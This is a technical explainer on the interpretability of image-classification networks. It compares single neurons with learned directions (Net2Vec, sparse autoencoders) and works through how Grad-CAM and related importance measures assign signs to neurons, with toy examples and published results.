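The idea that meaning might not reside in single neurons goes back at least to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which made the claim about random mixtures that Bau and colleagues later tested by rotating a layer. Szegedy and colleagues looked at the images that most activated single neurons in a network trained on handwritten digits and in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They then looked at the images with the highest values along random directions. An image's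 value along a direction is the sum of the neurons' activations, each multiplied by the direction's weight for that neuron.

The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron. In the digit network, for example, the images for one neuron showed digits with a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction showed digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning is in the space of activations as a whole, and that single neurons reveal no more of it than random directions do.

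The evidence for this claim was a visual inspection of the images with the highest activations, and Szegedy and colleagues note that this doesn't explain what happens on other inputs. The rotation test gave evidence against the claim, but only for random directions. To find out whether other directions represent concepts better than neurons do, researchers have to choose directions specifically to represent concepts.

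### Combinations chosen for a concept

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, did this using the Broden images. They start by arguing that a layer usually has far fewer neurons than there are concepts in complex scenes, so the network must represent at least some concepts with combinations of neurons.

For each of 682 concepts with pixel labels, the study first found the single neuron with the highest IoU on one set of images and measured its IoU on another set. It then learned a weight for every neuron in the layer. At each position in an image, the method adds up the weights of all neurons whose activations exceed their thresholds there, and marks the position as part of the concept if the total is above zero. Using a single neuron is the special case in which all weights but one are zero.

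Suppose a dog covers 20 of the 100 squares in a picture. A head neuron is active on eight squares of the dog and two outside it, so its IoU is 8/22 = 0.36. A fur neuron is active on ten other squares of the dog and six squares of a rug, so its IoU is 10/26 = 0.38. With a weight of 1 each, the two together mark 18 squares of the dog and eight others, and the IoU rises to 18/28 = 0.64. A third neuron is active on exactly the six rug squares and has a weight of −1.5. Adding it outweighs the fur neuron's contribution on the rug and removes those squares, which raises the IoU to 18/22 = 0.82 even though the third neuron isn't active on any part of the dog.

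In AlexNet, the learned combination did at least as well as the best single neuron for 75.7% of the concepts in the last convolutional layer and 91.6% in the first. Combinations improved performance by a factor of two to four across several networks trained with human labels, and by a factor of five to six for networks trained without them. Relatively few neurons were enough for many concepts. Average IoU peaked with the eight most heavily weighted neurons for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours.

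The combinations have one advantage in this comparison, because they have hundreds of adjustable weights, whereas the single-neuron method only picks a neuron. Testing on separate images largely corrects for this, since any harm from the extra weights made the combination's result worse. Most of the concepts for which a single neuron did better had few training examples or covered less than 1% of an image on average.

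Fong and Vedaldi also checked individual images and found that, for "dog" and "train", the best single neuron had an IoU of zero on many images that contained the concept, often because no part of its feature map reached the threshold. This is another example of low recall, which can't be seen by looking only at the images that activate a neuron most.

The weights show that information about a concept is available across the layer, but not that the rest of the network uses it in the same way. For example, researchers can use labelled images of dogs to learn a combination of neurons that detects dogs, but the network itself may never compute that combination.

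### Directions found without labels

Dictionary learning looks for directions without a list of concepts. It tries to describe every set of activations in a layer as a sum of a few directions from a fixed collection, the dictionary:

activations ≈ z₁ × d₁ + z₂ × d₂ + …

Here, each d is a direction and each z is the amount of that direction in the image. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns the directions and how to compute the amounts. Its encoder turns the activations into amounts, most of which should be zero, and its decoder uses these amounts and the dictionary of directions to rebuild the activations. The dictionary usually has more directions than the layer has neurons.

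In the example with dogs, birds and cars, a suitable dictionary would be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A car is one unit of the third direction. One could also write it as one dog plus one bird, but this uses two directions, so the preference for zeros favours the car. The same preference would wrongly identify a picture of a dog and a bird as a car.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1, where researchers had already identified an incomplete family of curve-detecting neurons. The directions found with the autoencoders included curve detectors that filled some of the gaps in this family. Other directions split some polysemantic neurons into parts with a clearer meaning. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended this work to later layers.

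In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people find such directions easier to understand than single neurons. They ran three online experiments with 481 recruits, using a ResNet50 and a VGG16 trained on ImageNet. They found the directions by non-negative matrix factorisation, a form of dictionary learning in which neither the directions nor the amounts of each direction can contain negative numbers. For each of 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the layer's activations on those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

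In each trial, participants saw nine images on the right with high activations for a neuron or a direction, and nine contrasting images on the left. They then chose which of two further images belonged with those on the right. In the first experiment, participants could sometimes find the answer from the subject of the images alone. For instance, if the contrasting images all showed monkeys, they could choose the picture without a monkey. The other two experiments reduced this problem by taking the contrasting images from the same or related categories.

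| Experiment | Network | Matched categories | Correct with neurons | Correct with directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences are statistically significant. The raw accuracies understate them, because guessing alone gives 50%. If participants guessed whenever they didn't recognise the pattern, then in the second experiment they recognised it in about 52% of trials with neurons and about 70% with directions. Accuracy with directions rose in deeper layers, which include those that Grad-CAM uses, while accuracy with neurons showed no clear trend. Colin and colleagues also checked that the directions affected the class scores at least as much as the neurons did.

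Like other tests based on top images, this one doesn't measure how often a direction is active without its concept. It also didn't include random directions, which had looked coherent to Szegedy and colleagues. The researchers said they only partly succeeded in matching the categories. But for ResNet50 the gap widened when the shortcut became harder to use, so the shortcut probably doesn't explain the advantage.

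Colin and colleagues also measured how concentrated the directions were, from 0 for an even mixture of all neurons to 1 for a single neuron. The average was 0.45 for VGG16 and 0.40 for ResNet50. In a layer of 512 neurons, an even mixture of about 166 neurons would score 0.45, and one of about 195 would score 0.40. A mixture with a few large weights and many small ones can have the same score, and would fit better with the small numbers of neurons in *Net2Vec*.

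There is less human evidence on sparse autoencoders for vision. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) had people compare the neurons in 1,000 pairs, and used their preferences to check an automatic score of how close a neuron comes to representing a single concept. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared this score with several others in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Their autoencoders were for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches instead of using convolutions.

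One of the other scores tests whether a description of a direction predicts its activations. A language model reads captions of image patches and the direction's activation on each, then describes the concept. It uses this description to predict the activations on patches of new images, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Average scores for 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although all the autoencoders rebuilt the original activations well. The scores showed no clear relation to the automatic score that people's preferences had supported.

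Captions leave out visual detail, which may partly explain a low score. In a survey, 16 people did the same task for two directions, "branches" and "water". The language model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.62, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to tell whether the directions from a vision autoencoder match human concepts.

### The case for single neurons

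The network applies ReLU to each neuron separately, not to the directions, or mixtures of neurons, that researchers find later. If two neurons have sums of −1 and 3, ReLU turns them into 0 and 3. If ReLU were applied instead to the mixtures (−1 + 3)/√2 = 1.41 and (3 + 1)/√2 = 2.83, it would leave them unchanged because both are positive. This difference between neurons and arbitrary mixtures may be one reason why training tends to align concepts with neurons.

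Explaining a network by its neurons also involves fewer choices. A dictionary depends on its size and on the method and images used to learn it, and it only approximates the activations. Mu and Andreas accept that studying single neurons can't find concepts distributed over several, but point out that it describes the unmodified network and avoids debates about how complex a learned detector may be. Researchers can also turn a neuron on or off while the network runs and observe the result, as *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) does.

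For some neurons, the evidence includes much more than the images that activate them most. Olah and colleagues tested the curve detectors in InceptionV1 with artificial curves. Each neuron responded only to curves near its own orientation, and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated a picture, one curve neuron gradually became inactive as the neuron for the next orientation became active. They could also set the weights by hand and get a detector that behaved much like the original. Curves are simple shapes detected in an early layer, but after thousands of hours of such work, Olah and colleagues believe that most neurons, or in some cases other directions, are understandable.

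Fong and Vedaldi compared each neuron's own IoU for a concept with its weight in the learned combination for that concept, counting negative weights as zero. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the two were significantly correlated for 82% of concepts. The neurons that Network Dissection would label "dog" therefore tend to have large weights in the dog combination too. "Dog" may be a fair label for such a neuron, though the neuron is only part of the network's representation of dogs.

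### The sign of a neuron and the sign of a concept

Suppose a classifier has a class "garage" and a linear layer after its last neurons. One neuron responds to both cats and cars, and another only to cars. A cat in the picture adds 2 to the activation of the first neuron, and a car adds 2 to both. The garage weights are −1.5 for the cat-and-car neuron and 2.5 for the car neuron:

| Added to the picture | Effect through the cat-and-car neuron | Effect through the car neuron | Change in garage score |
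|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Car | −3 | +5 | +2 |

The negative weight on the cat-and-car neuron lowers the garage score for both cats and cars. Training may have made the weight negative only because of cats, which are common in living rooms, and the network has to distinguish living rooms from garages. The reduction for cars does little harm because the car neuron raises the garage score by more than the cat-and-car neuron lowers it.

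If the neuron is named "cat", the Grad-CAM rule correctly implies that the garage score would be higher without a cat. If Network Dissection names it "car", the weight is the same, but the rule now wrongly implies that the score would be higher without a car. Removing the car would actually lower the score by 2.

Mu and Andreas found a similar problem with a positive weight. One neuron that contributed to the class "clean room" also detected ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the prediction changed to "clean room". This did not happen consistently in other networks, which suggests it was specific to this one. The igloo must have changed the activations of other neurons too, so this neuron may not have been the only cause.

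For a concept spread over several neurons, the sign has to come from all of them together. If a concept adds d_k to the activation of neuron k, it changes a linear class score by

w_1 × d_1 + w_2 × d_2 + …

For the car, this is (−1.5) × 2 + 2.5 × 2 = 2. When the score isn't linear, gradients replace the weights, and the result is only reliable for small changes.

Some methods also allow a direction to point either way along the same line. Reversing the direction turns a positive importance into a negative one, so the sign can't be interpreted without knowing which way represents the concept. Non-negative factorisation and neurons after ReLU avoid this ambiguity because their values can't fall below zero.

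A direction that detects a concept well may also differ from the change the concept causes in the layer. In the garage example, the car neuron by itself detects cars perfectly, since cats don't affect it. But a car also activates the cat-and-car neuron. If the car neuron's weight were 1 instead of 2.5, a car would change the garage score by −3 + 2 = −1, even though the car neuron's weight would still be positive.

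## How a neuron's importance for a class is calculated

In the garage example, the signs came from the weights of a linear layer. Grad-CAM takes them from gradients instead. The importance of neuron k for class c is

α_k^c = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A_ij^k

Here A_ij^k is the neuron's activation at row i and column j of its feature map, and ∂S_c/∂A_ij^k is the gradient of the class score with respect to that activation. Σ_ij adds up the gradients over all positions, and Z is the number of positions. In VGG-16 the last feature maps have 14×14 positions, so each α is an average of 196 gradients. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every neuron in the layer, so calculating α takes very little computation.

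### Pooling and a linear layer

For a network that ends with global average pooling and a linear layer, we can work out α by hand. The class score is again

S_c = Σ_k w_k^c × F_k, where F_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij A_ij^k

Suppose a single activation of neuron k goes up by a small amount d. The average F_k then goes up by d/Z, and the score goes up by w_k^c × d/Z. The gradient is therefore w_k^c/Z, and it is the same at every position. The average of Z equal numbers is that number, so

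α_k^c = w_k^c / Z

Z is positive and the same for every neuron in the layer, so each neuron's α has the same sign as its weight, and ranking the neurons by α gives the same order as ranking them by weight. In the toy classifier, if each feature map has four positions, the importances for "bookstore" are 2/4 = 0.5 for the shelf neuron, −0.25 for the water neuron and −0.125 for the sky neuron. If F_k is the sum of the activations instead of their average, α equals the weight.

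The result does not depend on the activations, so the water neuron has an importance of −0.25 even on the test image, where it is inactive and contributes nothing to the score. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) uses the regression y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to explain the difference between global and local explanations. The coefficients w₁ and w₂ are a global explanation because they describe the model, while the products w₁x₁ and w₂x₂ are a local explanation because they describe one prediction. With pooling and a linear layer, α is a global explanation, so the neurons with the five highest and five lowest importances for "bookstore" are the same for every photograph.

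### Deeper networks

For networks like VGG-16, which have ReLUs between the last feature maps and the class scores, Selvaraju and colleagues describe α as a "partial linearization" of the later layers. As long as none of the ReLUs switches on or off, these layers act as a linear function plus a constant. Backpropagation finds the slope of that function by multiplying the weights of successive layers, leaving out paths through inactive ReLUs.

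As an invented example, suppose a water neuron with activation a affects the score of the class "beach" like this:

y = ReLU(a) − 2 × ReLU(a − 1)

Some water speaks for a beach, but a picture with nothing but water is more likely to show the open sea. The second ReLU becomes active only when a is above 1, and then it lowers the score:

| Activation a | Score y | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
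| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −1 |

Between 0 and 1, the gradient is the same for every image, but it changes sign when the second ReLU switches on. In a deeper network, the same neuron can therefore have positive importance for a class on one image and negative importance on another.

One experiment bears on how often this happens. In *Choose Your Neuron*, Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018) used neuron importances to build classifiers for classes without training images, so they needed importances that were typical of a class. They computed α on 10,000 random images for the neurons in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on photographs of animal species. They then compared the order of the neurons between images using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. The average was 0.817 for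 images of the same class and 0.076 for images of different classes.

The low figure between classes means that α doesn't just pick out neurons that matter for every class. The high figure within classes suggests that reversals like the one in the beach example are not the norm. *Choose Your Neuron* offers the partial explanation that two images of the same class are more likely to have the same ReLUs active, which makes their gradients identical. But an average over a whole layer could hide frequent reversals in a few neurons. A neuron with an importance near zero can also change sign while barely moving in the ranking.

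Stability also does not show that the sign is being interpreted correctly. With pooling and a linear layer, the correlation between importances within a class would be exactly 1 by construction, even if the neurons' names were wrong. The same study found that importances depended only weakly on the content of the image and could be computed for a class from images of other things. This makes α useful for describing a class but somewhat less suited to the method's purpose of explaining a decision about one image.

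### Other measures of importance

There are several other ways to measure how much a neuron matters, and all of them can be positive or negative.

**Gradient times activation** multiplies each activation by its own gradient and adds up the products:

Σ_ij A_ij^k × ∂S_c/∂A_ij^k

With pooling and a linear layer, the gradient times the activation is w_k^c × F_k, the neuron's contribution. Using this product in other networks means assuming that the gradient stays the same as the activation falls to zero, which can produce large errors. For the earlier score max(2a − 3, 0) at a = 2, the gradient is 2, so the product is 4, although the whole score is only 1.

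**The ablation effect** is the score with the neuron minus the score without it:

S_c(A) − S_c(A with A^k = 0)

Measuring a neuron's importance by replacing its activation with a fixed value requires no assumption about gradients, but it takes a separate run of the network for each neuron. The fixed value can be zero or another value, such as the neuron's average activation over many images.

**Integrated gradients** were originally a measure of the importance of pixels. The method starts from a baseline image x′, often a black one, and changes it gradually into the actual image x. If t is the fraction of the way, from 0 to 1, the importance of pixel i is

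IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂S_c/∂x_i dt

where the integral averages the gradient over all the images along the way.

**Conductance** extends this to neurons. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, split each pixel's gradient into the part that passes through each neuron. For a single activation a, the conductance is

Cond(a) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ (∂S_c/∂a) × (∂a/∂x_i) dt

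and the conductance of a whole filter is the sum over its positions. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. At each small step from the black image to the real one, take the change in the neuron's activation, multiply it by the gradient of the score at that point, and add up the results. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) derives this equivalence. The conductances of all neurons in a layer add up to the difference in score between the two images, a property that Dhamdhere and colleagues call completeness. Neither α nor gradient times activation has it in general.

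The choice of baseline affects the sign of a neuron's conductance. Suppose a neuron has a weight of −1 in a linear layer, and its activation is 0.5 on the baseline image and 0 on the actual image. Its conductance is −1 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.5, which is positive because the weight is negative and the activation fell. But setting the activation to zero on the actual image would have no effect, because it is already zero.

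**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are neurons. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, used them to measure how much each filter contributes to a network's predictions and performance. Let v(T) be the result when only the neurons in the set T are working, and n the number of neurons. The Shapley value of neuron k is

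φ_k = Σ_T [ |T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(T with k) − v(T) )

where the sum runs over all sets T that don't include k, and |T| is the number of neurons in T. This is the same as adding the neurons to the network one at a time, noting how much the result changes when k joins, and averaging over every possible order. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) uses the same idea to find the neurons most responsible for changes in a prediction.

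Averaging over many sets matters when neurons duplicate one another. Suppose two shelf neurons both have an activation of 2, and the bookstore score is their sum, capped at 2. Removing either neuron alone leaves the score at 2, so both have an ablation effect of zero. Their gradients are also zero, because slightly changing either activation doesn't change the score. Yet removing both lowers the score from 2 to 0. When Shapley values are calculated, whichever neuron is added first raises the score by 2 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1, the average of the two orders.

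Computing exact Shapley values is infeasible for a real network. A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10^154 possible subsets, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values from samples. The meaning of a Shapley value depends on v. If v is the score of a class on one image, a positive value means that the neuron tends to raise that score. If v is the network's accuracy over a dataset, a positive value means that the neuron helps accuracy, but it could raise or lower any particular class score.

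### When the signs disagree

In a network with pooling and a linear layer, the choice of measure makes little difference to the sign of a neuron's importance. Gradient times activation, the ablation effect, conductance from a baseline with zero activations, and the Shapley value of the class score all equal w_k^c × F_k. Activations after ReLU can't be negative, so α has the same sign as these measures whenever the neuron is active. The measures disagree because of non-linear layers or the choice of baseline.

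The beach example shows how this can happen. At a = 1.5, the score is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the measures give these values:

| Measure | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| α | −1 | Would slightly more activation raise the score? |
| Gradient times activation | −1.5 | How much would the score fall without the neuron if the gradient stayed the same? |
| Ablation, activation set to 0 | 0.5 | How much does the score fall if the neuron is off? |
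| Ablation, activation set to 1 | −0.5 | How much does the score fall if the neuron has an activation of 1 instead? |
| Conductance, starting at a = 0 | 0.5 | How much of the change in score since the baseline came through this neuron? |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | How much does the neuron add on average as neurons join in every possible order? |

The gradient is −1 because a little more water would lower the score. Removing the neuron would lower the score from 0.5 to 0, so its ablation effect is 0.5. Conductance is also 0.5, because the score rises by 1 and then falls by 0.5 along the path from 0 to 1.5. The Shapley value equals the ablation effect here because there is only one neuron.

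These values are all correct, but they measure different things, and the Grad-CAM rule uses a measure of one thing as a measure of another. Under that rule, the negative α means that the absence of water raises the beach score. But if a picture without water gives the neuron an activation of 0, the absence of water lowers the score. If the activation is still 1, perhaps because the neuron also responds to blue sky, the absence of water does raise it. So even the ablation effect shows how the absence of a concept changes the score only if the replacement value is the activation the neuron would have had without the concept.

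Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four measures with the ablation effect in GoogLeNet. The measures were conductance, gradient times activation, activation alone, and internal influence, which is the average gradient along the path from the black image to the photograph. For each measure, they took the ten filters with the highest values on each of 100 ImageNet photographs, switched these filters off one at a time, and recorded how much the score of the predicted class fell.

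Another experiment used each measure to choose a few filters, then trained a simple classifier on those filters alone to tell five classes apart. The accuracies in the table are totals over four such sets of classes.

| Measure | Correlation with ablation effect | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 87.8% |
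| Internal influence | 0.49 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% | 60.5% |

The 0.92 for gradient times activation suggests that in GoogLeNet, the gradient usually predicts fairly well what happens when one of the most important filters is switched off. Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that the test favours this measure, because removing one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient. They prefer conductance, which did better at choosing informative filters.

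They didn't test α, but internal influence is the most similar measure in the table, because neither takes account of how active the neuron is. Removing a neuron that is hardly active can make almost no difference, even if its gradient is large. This probably explains much of the gap between 0.49 and 0.92. The gap also appeared when they removed several filters together. Switching off the filters with the highest conductance changed the prediction after 3.7 filters on average, while switching off the ten with the highest internal influence changed it for only five of the 100 photographs.

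These correlations reflect the size of the effects as well as their direction, and they cover only the filters with the highest values. They don't measure how often a negative α goes with a positive ablation effect. Dhamdhere and colleagues mention that other measures gave wrong signs in a real network, but it was a text network that classified reviews as positive or negative.

### What averaging over positions hides

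The neuron in the beach example had a single activation, but a real neuron has a map of activations, and the class score may respond differently to each position. Averaging the gradients over these positions is another reason the sign of the importance can be misleading.

Suppose a network's linear layer is connected directly to the feature maps, with a separate weight for each position. The sky neuron has a 2×2 map, and its weights for the class "field" are 1 at each upper position and −2 at each lower one. The average is (1 + 1 − 2 − 2)/4 = −0.5, so α is negative. But in an ordinary photograph of a field, the sky is at the top. If the activations are 1 in the upper row and 0 in the lower row, the neuron adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the score. Under the Grad-CAM rule, the negative α means that the field score would be higher without the sky, but removing the neuron would lower the score by 2. If the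 lower weights were −1 instead, α would be zero, which would suggest that the neuron is irrelevant.

This is the objection behind HiResCAM, the method that Draelos and Carin propose. They point out that multiplying a feature map by α can only keep the pattern of the map or turn all of it upside down. If the gradients are positive in some places and negative in others, the average blurs this out. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the neurons:

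HiResCAM = Σ_k (∂S_c/∂A^k) ⊙ A^k

where ⊙ means multiplying position by position. For networks that end in a single fully connected layer, Draelos and Carin prove that the resulting heat map highlights exactly the places that raise the class score. Grad-CAM has no such guarantee. With global average pooling, the gradient is the same at every position and the two methods give the same map.

Draelos and Carin proposed their correction for heat maps, but it also works for a list of neurons. Adding up the values in one neuron's part of the HiResCAM map gives gradient times activation. For the sky neuron this is 2, which has the correct sign.

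Ralekar, Choudhary and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System*, found the same problem when they applied Grad-CAM to a network that recognised Devanagari and Latin letters. For some letters, the heat map was empty. When α is negative, the whole feature map counts against the class, including places where the neuron helps, and the strongest activations count against it most. They used the same fix as HiResCAM.

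They also explain why averages may be negative so often. After training, the weights in the last layer of their network had a mean slightly below zero, about −0.0017. Averaging over many positions cancels out the random differences between weights but doesn't change their mean. In a made-up example, suppose the weights are independent and normally distributed with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. About 46% of single weights are then positive. An average over 14×14 positions has the same mean, but its standard deviation is only 1/14, or 0.07, so only about 8% of neurons have a positive α.

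This is only a rough model, because real weights are not independent. A neuron that helps a class in one location will usually help it in neighboring locations too. Still, the model is a reason to be careful with weakly negative importances in networks of this kind, since some of them may reflect a small tendency shared by all the weights rather than the neuron's concept.

### Negative values in heat maps

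Most people meet α in a heat map, where negative values largely disappear from view. Grad-CAM computes the map as

L^c = ReLU( Σ_k α_k^c × A^k )

The ReLU applies to the weighted sum and not to the importances, so neurons with a negative importance still affect the result. Take the toy classifier's weights for "library" as the importances (leaving out the factor 1/Z), which are 1.5 for shelf, −1 for water and −1.5 for sky. Suppose the left half of a picture shows shelves and the right half shows a window with a few shelves beside it:

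| | Shelf activation | Water activation | Sky activation | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left half | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Right half | 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.75 − 1.8 = −1.05 | 0 |

The sky neuron cancels out the shelves on the right. If the ReLU applied to the importances instead of the sum, the right half would have a value of 0.75. Selvaraju and colleagues apply it to the sum because they want to show only what counts in favour of the class, and they expect negative regions to belong to other classes in the picture.

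To show what counts against a class, the paper reverses the sign of every gradient and keeps the other steps the same. It calls the result a counterfactual explanation. In the example, the left half becomes −2.25, which is then set to 0, and the right half becomes 1.05, so the map highlights the window. According to the paper, removing the contents of the highlighted regions would make the network more confident in the class.

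The water neuron has an importance of −1, but its activation is zero everywhere, so the product is zero and the neuron doesn't change either map. A Grad-CAM heat map can show that the presence of something counts against a class, but not that its absence counts in favour of the class, because an absent thing has no location in the picture.

### The case for positive gradients only

Some later methods drop negative gradients altogether. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018), in *Grad-CAM++*, wanted better heat maps for pictures with several objects of the same class. With a plain average, a neuron that is active in a small area may get a low importance just because the area is small. In their made-up example, three feature maps with 15, 4 and 2 active positions out of 80 get importances of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller objects fade from the heat map. Grad-CAM++ uses a weighted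 sum instead:

w_k^c = Σ_ij a_ij × ReLU(∂S_c/∂A_ij^k)

where the coefficients a_ij depend on the gradients and activations. The ReLU removes negative gradients before they can cancel positive ones. The argument for this is that positive gradients point to features that raise the class score, and a map of evidence for a class should be built from those.

The Grad-CAM++ paper tests its method by multiplying each picture by its heat map, which darkens everything the map doesn't highlight, and measuring how much the network's confidence in the class falls. On 2,510 photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset, the average drop was 28.5% for Grad-CAM and 19.5% for Grad-CAM++. When negative gradients were included again in Grad-CAM++, the drop rose to 32.4%, which was worse than Grad-CAM.

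Lerma and Lucas (2022) argue in *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients* that the coefficients add very little. They found several errors in the derivation. For example, it treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on the activations. In practice, the formula gives values close to 1/2 at nearly every position, with a few extreme values in the hundreds of thousands. If the coefficients are all about the same, Grad-CAM++ is Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero.

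They checked this on 4,219 photographs that the network classified correctly with a probability above 0.5, again multiplying the pictures by their heat maps. On average, the probability of the correct class was 1.24 times as high with Grad-CAM++ as with ordinary Grad-CAM, and 1.16 times as high with the simple version. With gradients taken after the softmax, the figures were 1.27 and 1.25. "Equivalent" is therefore a fair description in the second case and a slight exaggeration in the first, but most of the improvement in both cases comes from ignoring negative gradients.

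Lerma and Lucas also report that some software labeled "Grad-CAM" actually computes this positive version. That may be harmless or even helpful for heat maps, but it makes the rule about signs unusable. An average of numbers that can't be negative is never negative, so the "lowest" neurons in such a program are just those with an importance near zero. With pooling and a linear layer, every neuron with a negative weight would get exactly zero, so a neuron that strongly lowers the score would get the same value as one that does nothing.

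### Localization is a poor test of signs

Selvaraju and colleagues compared how well several versions of Grad-CAM locate objects in ImageNet photographs, though this comparison may not settle the question of negative values. They kept the parts of each heat map above 15% of its maximum, drew a box around the largest connected part, and compared this box with the object's true position. An image counts as an error if the predicted class is wrong or the box doesn't fit well enough.

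| Version | Localization error |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM as published | 59.65% |
| Without the ReLU on the weighted sum | 74.98% |
| Absolute values of the gradients | 58.19% |
| Largest gradient instead of the average | 59.96% |
| Guided ReLU | 59.14% |
| Deconvolution ReLU | 83.95% |

(The main results in an earlier version of the paper give 56.51% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, so these figures are best compared only with one another.)

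The last two versions change how gradients pass backwards through the ReLUs of the later layers. Deconvolution ReLU lets through only positive gradients. Because this raised the error to 83.95%, Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that negative gradients carry important information for telling classes apart. But guided ReLU also blocks negative gradients, and its error was slightly lower than that of the published method. The difference between the two is that guided ReLU also blocks gradients wherever the ReLU was inactive on the image, as ordinary backpropagation does, while deconvolution ReLU ignores this. The high error may therefore come mainly from sending gradients along paths that the network didn't use. (Selvaraju and colleagues did see guided ReLU do worse at separating classes in an example picture, so their conclusion may still be right for other reasons.)

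The version that uses absolute gradients treats a neuron that strongly lowers the class score the same as one that strongly raises it, and it had the lowest error of all. Since the boxes were slightly better without the signs, box quality is not evidence about what the signs mean.

Localization also can't test the importance assigned to inactive neurons. If the "sky" and "car" neurons from the bookstore explanation are inactive on the photograph, they add nothing to the heat map, so reversing the sign of their importance would leave the map, the box and the error unchanged.

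Another test in the paper is more direct because it measures the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of each photograph one at a time, recorded how the score changed, and compared the results with the heat map. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older method based on pixels. The correlation is weak, but it is some evidence that the highlighted places matter to the score. However, each place combines the effects of hundreds of neurons, so the test can't isolate the effect of any one of them. The tests of Grad-CAM++ have the same limitation. Checking whether the sign of a single neuron's importance is right requires changing that neuron, or the concept it is named after, and seeing whether the score rises or falls.

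## What each sign says about presence and absence

The third premise of the Grad-CAM rule is that when a neuron's importance for a class is negative, the absence of its concept raises the class score. Whether that is true depends partly on what "absence" means, and the toy classifier is enough to distinguish three meanings. It gave the test image a bookstore score of 2.9, from activations of 1.5 for shelf, 0 for water and 0.2 for sky, and weights of 2, −1 and −0.5 respectively.

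The sky neuron is active on this image and subtracts 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 from the score. If someone painted over the sky and the activation fell to 0, the score would rise to 3.0. In this sense, "the absence of sky raises the score" is a prediction about editing this image. The counterfactual heat maps of Selvaraju and colleagues rely on the same sense.

The water neuron is inactive, so removing it would not change the bookstore score. Its negative weight matters only in comparison with an imagined picture that contains water. If the neuron had an activation of 1, the score would be 1.9. In this sense the absence of water helps the bookstore score, but so does the absence of every other concept with a negative weight, and the size of the effect depends on the activation one imagines.

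In the third case, a neuron is active because something is missing. Supermarkets also have shelves, so a network might learn a neuron that detects shelves without food. Suppose we add such a neuron to the toy classifier, with a bookstore weight of 1 and an activation of ReLU(shelf − 2 × food), where "shelf" and "food" are activations in the previous layer. If shelf is 1.5 and food is 0, the neuron adds 1.5 to the bookstore score, which becomes 4.4. If food were 0.5 instead, the neuron's activation would fall to 0.5 and the score to 3.4. The absence of food therefore raises the score through a neuron with positive importance.

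Under all of these meanings, the sign of α does not show whether a concept is in the picture. The sky neuron, for example, has a negative importance on a picture that contains some sky, and removing the sky would raise the class score. An online tutorial, *4.1 Grad-CAM*, wrongly explains a negative importance as a sign that the concept is absent from the image, and says that this absence lowers the score.

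### Two signs to multiply

The food example shows that the sign of a concept's effect on the score depends on two other signs. One is the sign of the concept's effect on the neuron, and the other is the sign of the neuron's effect on the score. For small changes, the effect through one neuron is the change in activation times the gradient, so the two signs multiply:

| | Higher activation raises the score | Higher activation lowers the score |
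|---|---|---|
| **Concept raises the activation** | Presence raises the score (shelves) | Presence lowers the score (sky, water) |
| **Concept lowers the activation** | Presence lowers the score (food) | Presence raises the score (window frames) |

A window frame can raise the bookstore score by making a neuron with a negative weight less active. Suppose a neuron detects open sky and has a bookstore weight of −0.5, and a window frame around the sky reduces its activation from 1 to 0.4. The neuron then subtracts 0.2 from the score instead of 0.5, so the frame raises the score by 0.3.

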